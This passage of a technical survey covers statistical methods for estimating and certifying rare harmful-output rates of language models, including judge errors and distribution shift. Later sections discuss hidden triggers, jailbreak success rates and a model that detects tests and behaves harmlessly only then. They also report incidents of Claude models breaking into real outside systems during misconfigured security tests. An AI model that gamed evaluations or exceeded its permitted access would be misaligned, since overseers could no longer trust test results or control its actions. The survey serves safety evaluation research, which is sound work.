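With a = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.6%. Reducing it to one in a million takes 6 million samples, about 3 million of them from the original. Direct testing needs the same 3 million samples from the original, so the other 3 million, from the proposal, do not improve the certificate.

To do better, the auditor would need a limit on the weights of all harmful outputs, including those that never appear in the samples. If the proposal provably made every harmful output at least 1,000 times more likely, no weight could exceed 0.001, and the bound on unseen harm would be 0.003/n. The auditor could then certify a rate of one in a million with 3,000 harmless samples. Such a proof would amount to a limit on the maximum divergence within the harmful set. The auditor can compute the weight of any given text, but can't determine the largest weight among unseen texts by sampling.

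Angell and colleagues mix in the original model at every token, which gives a much weaker guarantee than mixing whole outputs. If half of each next-token probability comes from the original model, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so 100 tokens can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching to the original model after ten tokens reduces the limit to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. These adjustments keep the estimator unbiased and usually make it more precise, but they still allow weights as large as the one in the example.

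### Methods from statistical physics

Physicists often need the probability of an event that an ordinary simulation almost never reaches, such as a protein folding. Two groups have adapted the physicists' methods to language models. Both methods require that the auditor can choose the beginning of a text and have the original model continue it, but neither needs a less safe variant of the model. The lower bound for sample-only tests doesn't cover this kind of access, because it assumes complete and independent answers.

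Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give each text x a score s(x) and sample from a tilted version of the model:

P_b(x) = P(x) · exp(b · s(x)) / Z(b)

The number b sets how strongly the tilt favours high scores, and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To draw samples, the method starts from a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the original model rewrite the rest. For texts of fixed length, it always keeps the new version if the score has not dropped, and keeps it with probability exp(−b · d) if the score has dropped by d. With b = 1 and a drop of 2, that probability is about 14%. Repeating this process many times produces samples from the tilted distribution. The method raises b in steps, pools the samples from all the steps and reweights them to recover probabilities under the original model.

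They applied this method to the story-writing model TinyStories-8M to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, roughly 400 million, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could.

They also checked the errors more thoroughly than is usual in work on language models. They resampled whole chains of rewrites to get confidence intervals, discarded tilts at which separate chains disagreed, and verified that neighbouring tilts produced overlapping sets of scores. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates in the far tail by about as much as the estimates themselves, so those figures are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

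These checks can detect disagreement between chains, but not a kind of text that all of them have missed. Chains with a strong tilt tended to get stuck on gibberish, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru", which the readability formula scores as extremely difficult. The method also needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no label for harm doesn't indicate which harmless texts are closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest a stand-in such as a count of suspicious words, but this could easily miss harmful text that doesn't contain those words. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their own events, using somewhat more computing than their own method, it recorded no hits for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

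Liu and colleagues adapt the weighted ensemble method. The original model writes many texts in parallel and pauses every few tokens. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copies texts in sparse groups, and drops some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Suppose 5 of 100 texts look suspicious, and every text has a weight of 0.01. After the copying and dropping, there are 50 suspicious texts with a weight of 0.001 each and 50 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.019 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that the judge flags.

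The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. Liu and colleagues also derive its variance for large samples, σ²/N for N texts, and show that it beats direct sampling exactly when

σ² < p · (1 − p)

where p is the harm probability. Good groups contain texts with similar chances of turning harmful, which makes σ² small.

The measured gains are modest. For a toxic-story event with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version did as well as direct sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, matching it with only 0.38 times as many samples, probably because an unfinished story gives little sign of how it will end. The better versions used the model's internal activations for the early groupings, which requires access to its weights.

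Averaged over 40 runs, the best estimates were within about 4% of the reference, but single runs of 14,336 samples varied by around 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than the probability itself. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues varied by 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling. The 10- to 20-fold saving they found on larger models evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

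Weighted ensemble limits how much a bad guess about where harm will come from can increase the variance, whereas in importance sampling a poor proposal can increase it without limit. The formula of Liu and colleagues implies that if all groups receive equal numbers of texts, σ² is at most p(1 − p) times the number of groups times the number of stages. With two groups and ten stages, an auditor who groups the texts badly would need at most about 20 times as many samples as direct testing. But harm that gives no early sign stays in the ordinary-looking group, which in the example has 50 texts instead of 95, so the method is less likely than direct testing to find it.

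## Estimating and forecasting failures across many inputs

Single-query methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a query the auditor has chosen. The harm probability also depends on queries nobody has tried, and a few rare ones may account for most of it.

A test set of a few thousand queries probably won't contain any of these failures. Researchers have tried to estimate them anyway by making assumptions about how the model behaves on inputs outside the sample.

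### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem where they could check their estimates. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a particular target token the model's top choice. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

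The inputs are artificial, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, with each token drawn independently. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs and picked 256 target tokens that the model output at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. In 65,536 random inputs, a token with a rate of 10⁻⁵ appears 0.66 times on average, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁹ almost never appears.

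Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs, searching for inputs that produce the target token and reweighting them. The simpler search treats each position in the input separately. It calculates how much each token at that position would raise the target's score on average, and draws the tokens that raise it more often. This misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens are the same. The other search is a random walk that replaces one token at a time and spends more time on inputs that give the target a high score. The simpler search did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens.

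Both searches rely on finding the inputs that account for most of the target's probability. If a search finds no input that produces the target, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given code. No search would succeed, yet the probability of any particular code is easy to estimate at about 2⁻²⁵⁶, because the codes behave like random numbers.

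Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate rates without finding any triggering input. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. It runs n random inputs and records the final activations, from which the model calculates a score for every token. It then splits each set of activations into two parts, a and b, where a is the component in a direction that favours the target and b is everything else. Finally, it combines every a with every b, including those from different inputs:

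estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes the target the top choice) / n²

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the inputs used to compute the reference rates. The model doesn't have to run on these pairs, and sorting the a's removes the need to check every one.

Here the method assumes that a and b are independent to make up for the missing samples, but it chooses them only to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the target needs an unusually large a and an unusually large b, and each occurs in one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the target's rate is 10⁻⁸. But zero correlation across all inputs is also compatible with a rate of zero, if the two large values never occur together, or 10⁻⁴, if they always do.

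In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both searches did better than recombining activations, which did better than direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known rates of other tokens. The adjustment turns estimates of zero into small positive numbers, which helps the searches. An auditor would usually have no known rates to fit such a formula to.

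### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting writes a rare probability as a product of larger ones. Give every outcome a score s that reaches L₃ exactly when the rare event happens, and choose lower levels L₁ < L₂ < L₃. Then

P(s ≥ L₃) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂)

The method might draw 1,000 samples, set the first level so that a tenth of them reach it, and discard the rest. It copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level. It sets the next level the same way. After nine levels it has reached an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the copies at every level were as good as independent samples, the estimate would typically be off by about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same accuracy.

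Splitting is hard to apply to text, which can't change by small steps. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead apply it to the final activations, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The score is the target token's lead over the best other token, so it is negative until the target becomes the top choice. They fit a distribution to the activations that random inputs produce, sample from it, and move the samples in stages towards activations that would produce the target. They don't need an actual input that produces the target at any stage.

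The fitted distribution replaces the missing samples, so it has to be accurate for activations far more extreme than those in the data. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but gives extreme values more probability. The loss in their tuning runs was typically about five times higher with an ordinary bell curve. They also treat the components of the activations as independent after removing the correlations between them, so the method still relies on the kind of assumption that recombination makes. They traced some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tail. The method may also count activations that no text can produce.

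On the rarest tokens, the two input searches often returned zero because they could not find an input that produced the token within their limited budget, given the enormous number of possible sequences. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. The lowest reference rates are rough, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs.

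Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it. When the two errors cost about the same, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates cost much more, recombination did better than splitting. Wu and Hilton's own scoring rule is of the latter kind. For a true rate p and an estimate q, the loss is

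p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate a hundred times too low has a loss of about 94, and one a hundred times too high has a loss of 3.6. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu use a family of rules that keep this loss finite and let the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, since a false alarm means extra testing and an underestimate may mean releasing a dangerous model. Someone sorting through thousands of possible failures might prefer splitting, because false alarms would take time away from real problems. But the overestimates are only a tendency observed on three small models, so they don't provide an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

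### Learning the score from known failures

Splitting needs a score that shows how close each outcome is to failure. This score is simple to define for a target token, but nobody knows how to define one for most kinds of harm. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples. It converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that failures and normal cases lie in different regions, and scores new items by how close they are to the failures. This assumes that failures outside the sample lie in the same region as the known ones.

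They first estimated how often small changes to images of handwritten digits cause a classifier to misread them. Over 100 images, the average failure rate was 0.40%, and the method's average estimates were within 0.3% of that figure. An older version of splitting with a hand-made score gave an estimate of 0.96%. The learned score was clearly an improvement, but direct sampling works well at a rate of 0.4%, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method estimates the rates of very rare failures.

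In their other test, on jailbreaks, one language model rewrote harmful requests over up to 20 turns to get them past another, and a third judged the answers. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues then assumed that attackers make up a share η of users and multiplied the success rate by η. With η at one in a thousand, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. These failures are rare because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users are attackers, so the test doesn't show that the method can find a kind of attack that seldom works.

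The method doesn't estimate the jailbreak rate directly. It estimates the probability of a high score, P(A), and converts it into the probability of a jailbreak, P(T), with a correction from labelled data:

P(T) = P(A) × (share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks) / (share of jailbreaks that score high)

By Bayes' rule, this fraction equals P(T)/P(A), so anyone with enough labelled data from the target distribution to measure it accurately could also calculate the jailbreak rate from the same data. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Fitting a new correction to the new attacks reduced it to 2.9%.

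*SCARCE* also contains a theorem that holds even if the user chooses the stopping level after seeing the data. If no stage overestimates its probability on average, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value. It therefore gives a lower limit on the true rate, as an importance sampling estimate does, but a certificate needs an upper limit.

### Calculating a rate from the weights

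A network's weights determine its output for every input, so in principle one could calculate a failure rate without running the network on any samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, shows that calculating from the weights can beat sampling for one simple class of networks, those with random weights whose inputs are independent draws from a bell curve.

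In such a network, each unit adds up many weakly related values, so the sum roughly follows a bell curve. The method calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's values from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. It also tracks higher-order terms called cumulants, which describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. For random weights, these departures shrink as the network gets wider, so a few terms are enough. For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version reaches a given small error in roughly 1/n of the time sampling needs. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and their experiments use the more common ReLU function.

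To test the method on rare events, they estimated the probability that certain values inside networks 256 units wide exceed a threshold. The calculation took about as much computing as running 5,695 random inputs. With that budget, direct sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, the calculation's typical error was below 30%. Direct sampling would need about 6 million inputs to do as well. The calculation outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

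Instead of using samples, the method assumes that the weights have no special structure. Training gives them structure, and so does planting a hidden trigger. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Depth is also a problem, since at this width the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and none exists for the questions people ask a chatbot.

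They suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, which would probably require a record of how training produced them. They also conjecture that, given such a record, reasoning from the weights can always match sampling. If so, one could estimate, without running any games, how often one chess program beats another. The networks in the theorem still differ greatly from any deployed language model.

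### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to try to forecast how bad the worst query in a large deployment of a full-sized commercial model will be. They use each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A query with p = 10⁻⁶ may never produce a harmful answer in testing, so these probabilities contain information that a count of failures does not.

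They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, using each score's rank to estimate the share of queries that exceed it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, and inverting the formula for ψ converts that score to a probability.

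On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast p for the worst query in 10,000 is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, and for the worst in a million it is about 0.3%.

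Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three types, and a straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue only informally that the scores should belong to this type. Even if they do, the line is accurate only far enough out in the tail, and ten scores from a small test may not be that far out. The method therefore assumes that the line continues where it has no queries. It also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

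The main test of the forecasts used 100,000 queries that a language model wrote about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with measured values for sets of up to 90,000, which is 900 times the size of the smallest sample. A separate test used multiple-choice questions and system prompts for various jobs, and measured how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the method being tested fits a line to the top ten.

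| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a given harmful sentence | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of queries likely to elicit a harmful keyword | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.7 orders of magnitude |
| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |
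| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.05 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Errors were smaller with larger test sets, and with 1,000 queries the error in the first row was a factor of between 16 and 29. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work, reports that 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings for the first row, 72% were that close. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but 34% of them were too low and would have made a model look safer than it was. With the bell curve, 72% were too low.

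Most of these tests measure the probability of one particular sentence. Estimating the total probability of harmful advice in any wording requires sampling. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether this probability would exceed one half. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used, might reduce the number of answers needed.

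A harmful answer can be likely to appear somewhere across many queries even when no single query regularly produces one, as Jones and colleagues found in some cases.

### Why the forecasts can be too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that these forecasts are typically too high, but can be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model fails badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into three parts plus a remainder that is small for many distributions.

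The forecast tends to be too high, partly because of how the method ranks the test scores. With 1,000 test queries, it puts the chance that a query exceeds the highest score at one in 1,001. The true chance is usually lower, averaging about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. For the tenth-highest score the difference is much smaller, one in 105 instead of one in 100. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply on average, which raises the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this overestimate isn't a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the number of scores used, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail.

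Another part of the forecast error comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. The direction of the error depends on the model, and a small test set may not reveal it.

The third part is the most serious for safety. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 5% chance of including one, but a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance. In most tests, then, the line is fitted only to the other queries, and it could predict a worst elicitation probability of one in a thousand when the true value is close to 1. A better fitting method wouldn't help, because the ordinary queries may contain no information about the rare kind.

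This also happens with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts to 2,050 deployment prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, perhaps because they generated all the queries about a given substance by giving one instruction to one model. Prompts from many people are likely to include more unusual kinds.

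Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the model much less likely to reveal them.

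A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Schwarzer and Niekum guard against this by blocking changes that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. When they left out this safeguard and always divided the inputs in the same way, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing a new password rose from about 11% to over 50%. On the WildChat prompts, they used a form of training that changes the model as little as possible, and it reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

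The training makes up for the missing samples by assuming that future inputs will be of the same kinds as the training inputs, so the training inputs have to include the rare, dangerous ones. A developer who has such a collection can make forecasts from later, smaller tests more reliable, but the training doesn't protect against kinds of queries missing from the collection.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that if the test and deployment distributions differ, the forecast can be wrong by any amount in a large enough deployment, however small the KL divergence between the two distributions. The mixture that reached the additive bound is an example. If one deployment query in a million is of a very dangerous kind that is absent from the test distribution, the KL divergence from the test distribution to the deployment distribution is only about one in a million. But after a few million queries,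 the worst one is almost certainly of that kind.

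## From a tested rate to a claim about deployment

If a test of 3 million outputs finds no harmful ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the probability of harm is at most one in a million. That bound assumes a perfect judge and queries like those in the test. Real judges make mistakes, and real users ask other things, sometimes to get a harmful answer. A claim about deployment has to allow for all of this, and most of the allowances are harder to justify than the original count.

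### Harmful outputs that the judge misses

Let p be the harm probability. The judge's catch rate is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. It flags a randomly drawn output with probability

flag rate = (catch rate) · p + (false alarm rate) · (1 − p)

The flag rate is therefore at least the catch rate times p. If the judge flags none of n outputs, the rule of three limits the flag rate to 3/n, so

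p ≤ 3 / (n · catch rate)

With 3 million outputs and a judge that catches 90% of harmful ones, the bound rises from 1.0 to 1.1 in a million. Even a judge that misses half of all harmful outputs only doubles the bound, as long as the auditor knows the judge's catch rate.

To estimate the judge's catch rate, the auditor needs harmful examples. Suppose the judge catches 90 out of 100. The auditor can then be 97.5% confident that the true catch rate is at least 82%. If the auditor also uses 97.5% confidence for the clean test, so that both statements hold with 95% confidence, the bound becomes 1.5 in a million.

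Finding the right examples is harder. A model that does harm once in a million outputs would have to produce about 100 million outputs to supply 100 harmful ones, and somebody would have to recognize them. In practice the examples come from jailbreaks, other models or less safe variants, so they measure how well the judge catches harms that are easy to produce. The judge might catch 99% of bomb instructions and 1% of subtly wrong drug doses. If the tested model's rare harms are all wrong doses, 3 million unflagged outputs give a bound of one in 10,000 on the rate of harm. If the judge catches none of the wrong doses, unflagged outputs give no bound, however many there are.

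Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, missed a rare failure in 2026 at an even earlier stage, when choosing what to examine. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected exercises that were meant to be simulated to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. But the scan relied on an AI agent to find transcripts with possible internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

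The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. One stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure what share the scan catches. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by one outside partner, so a scan that catches one will probably catch the others, and may miss more incidents of a different kind.

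### False alarms

If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, 3 million harmless outputs produce about 3,000 flags. An auditor who counts every flag as a harm can't get the bound much below one in 1,000, however many outputs the model produces. Even a false alarm rate of one in 50,000 would produce about 60 flags.

One remedy is to measure the false alarm rate and subtract it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal test. People label a small set of outputs to estimate the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The method uses the equation above to convert the highest acceptable failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate, then lowers that limit to allow for chance variation in both sets.

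In one comparison, Feng and colleagues use an acceptable failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It then flags 26.25% of the outputs of a model that fails 25% of the time. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model would pass if the judge flagged less than about 25.5% of its outputs. When the auditor estimates the error rates from 100 labels, of which 25 are failures, that limit falls to about 22.2%. A model then has an even chance of passing at a failure rate of about 20%, instead of 24%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

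The gap is much larger at low rates. If the acceptable rate is one in a million, the catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, a harmful output rate at the limit raises the flag rate only from 0.1% to about 0.10009%. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, a perfectly harmless model then needs about 3.3 billion judged outputs for an even chance of passing, even if the auditor knows the false alarm rate exactly. Estimating the false alarm rate accurately enough takes at least that many human labels, whereas 3 million would be enough without an automated judge. The method is useful for fairly common failures.

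*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data to estimate the failure rate, and adds constraints on how bad the judge can be. An auditor could use a justified lower limit on the catch rate directly in the bound. But the limit has to be justified for the rare harms, and a small set of human labels will rarely contain one. If harm occurs once in a million outputs, 100 labelled outputs have a one-in-10,000 chance of including any.

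For rare harms, it is usually better to have people check the flagged outputs. Reading 3,000 is feasible, and if the reviewers judge them all harmless, the bound is again 3/(n · catch rate). The catch rate is now the probability that the judge flags a harmful output and the reviewer agrees. If the judge flags 95% of harmful outputs and the reviewer recognizes 95% of those, the catch rate is about 90%.

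A judge could also abstain when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether answers to questions are correct. When it is uncertain it searches the web, and if it remains uncertain it leaves the case to a person. With a chosen confidence, the error rate among the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit. For rare harm, an auditor would instead need a limit on the share of harmful outputs that the judge confidently labels harmless. If one output in a million is harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless is wrong only once in a million outputs, but it misses every harmful one.

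### When the queries change

The additive bound also applies when the model stays the same and only the queries change. The deployment bound is then the tested bound plus the total variation distance between test and deployment queries. If that distance is 0.01, a tested bound of 1.1 in a million becomes a deployment bound of slightly more than 1%.

A limit on the ratio of the probabilities works much better. If no query is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the test, the bound is multiplicative, as it was for the maximum divergence:

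deployment harm probability ≤ W · (test harm probability)

With W = 10, the test includes every kind of query at least a tenth as often as deployment does, so a bound of 1.1 in a million on the test distribution becomes 11 in a million in deployment. This bound holds even if the total variation distance between the two distributions is as large as 0.9.

W is hard to establish because it has to hold for every query within a category. A developer can compare broad categories, and might find that chemistry questions make up 5% of the test and 20% of deployment, a ratio of 4. But suppose one narrow kind of chemistry question has a probability of one in 10 million in the test and one in 100,000 in deployment, a ratio of 100. This kind will most likely not appear at all in 3 million test queries, but it will appear about 10,000 times a day in a deployment with a billion queries a day. Ignoring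 differences in phrasing would also be unsafe, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query can change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

Before release, the deployment queries don't exist yet, so the developer has to predict them. After release, the developer has logs of past queries, but a new product, a new language or a news story can change what users ask next. If users could send even one query that the test could never have produced, W is infinite.

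A developer can allow for exceptions, a share δ of deployment queries for which the ratio may exceed W. The bound is then δ plus W times the tested rate. For the bound to be useful when the rate is near one in a million, δ must also be about one in a million. Showing that δ is this small takes roughly 3 million deployment queries with no exceptions among them, and a reliable way to recognize an exception.

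Anthropic's incidents give an idea of how much the mix of inputs can matter. The scan of tests with possible internet access found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wide scan found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Anyone who applied the wide scan's rate to a workload of tests with possible internet access would underestimate the incident rate by a factor of about 2,600.

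The system itself can also change. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and changed its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful outputs, and an auditor certifies the model with the filter on. If the filter then fails to run on 1% of traffic, harmful outputs are 1,000 times as common in that 1%, and the overall rate is about 11 times the rate the auditor certified.

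### Hostile queries and hidden triggers

Users who want a harmful answer contribute to the harm probability in proportion to their share of queries and their rate of success. If one query in 100,000 is hostile and 10% of hostile queries succeed, they alone add

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. That doubles a certified bound of the same size. At a billion queries a day, it means 10,000 hostile queries and 1,000 harmful answers.

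A 10% success rate is plausible, since Wang and colleagues measured 5% to 25% for jailbreak attempts over several turns. But it understates what a persistent attacker can do, because 22 independent attempts at that rate give a 90% chance of at least one success. If a working prompt spreads and the success rate rises to 100%, the same share of hostile queries adds ten in a million to the probability of a harmful output.

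Developers can test attacks separately. If 300 independent attempts by a team of testers all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of attacks like theirs, and the addition to the harm probability falls to one in 10 million. But the 300 attempts sample only the methods the testers thought of, and attackers can switch to new methods when old ones stop working. The share of hostile queries isn't stable either, and may rise when an attack becomes known.

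A model can also contain hidden triggers that no efficient test of its behaviour would reveal. Independent test queries still provide good evidence about ordinary users, who would almost never enter the trigger by accident. But someone who knows the trigger can enter it deliberately. If the trigger has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ in the test and appears in one deployment query in a million, it is 10²⁴ times as likely in deployment, and the test provides no useful bound. Deployment queries also stop being independent if the trigger becomes public and thousands of people try it on the same day.

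The trigger could even be a sign that the model is in use and not in a test. Suppose a model recognizes a share ρ of tests, behaves harmlessly whenever it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. If recognition has nothing to do with the query, then

harm probability in use = (tested harm probability) / (1 − ρ)

Harmful outputs are 1.75 times as common in deployment as in the test if ρ = 43%, and a thousand times as common if ρ = 99.9%. The simple formula fails if the model recognizes dangerous test queries more easily than other test queries. A model that recognized every dangerous test query could pass any test of this kind.

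In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigation of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The audits may also be easier to recognize as tests than ordinary queries are. The 43% is therefore a reason to distrust a factor of 1, but it can't be used as ρ in a certificate.

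### One certificate, step by step

Suppose a developer samples 3 million independent outputs and its judge, which is known to catch 90% of the model's harmful outputs, flags none of them. The developer can justify a W of 10 for ordinary queries. It treats hostile queries separately, and expects them to make up one query in 100,000 and to succeed 10% of the time.

| Step | Calculation | Bound on the harm probability |
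|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 3 / 3,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Missed harms | divide by 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Changed queries | multiply by 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hostile queries | add 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a billion queries a day, the bound for ordinary queries allows about 11,000 harmful outputs, and hostile queries add another 1,000. The true number for ordinary queries could be zero, but the developer can't rule out 11,000 on this evidence, even though the test produced no harmful outputs.

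The 95% confidence covers only sampling error in the 3 million outputs. If the developer had also estimated the catch rate and W, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three statements hold could be as low as 85%. The calculation doesn't account for a trigger or for a kind of harm that the judge can't recognize.

A larger test reduces only the part of the bound that comes from ordinary queries. To lower that part to an average of one harmful output a day, the developer would need about 33 billion clean outputs with the same judge and the same W. The thousand harmful answers to hostile queries would remain in the bound. If a better estimate lowered W from 10 to 2, the bound would fall by as much as it would with five times as many clean outputs.

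Without a justified W, the developer could still use the test to forecast the worst deployment queries. But such forecasts can be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and they are least reliable for kinds of query that the test missed.

### Judging a claim of low risk

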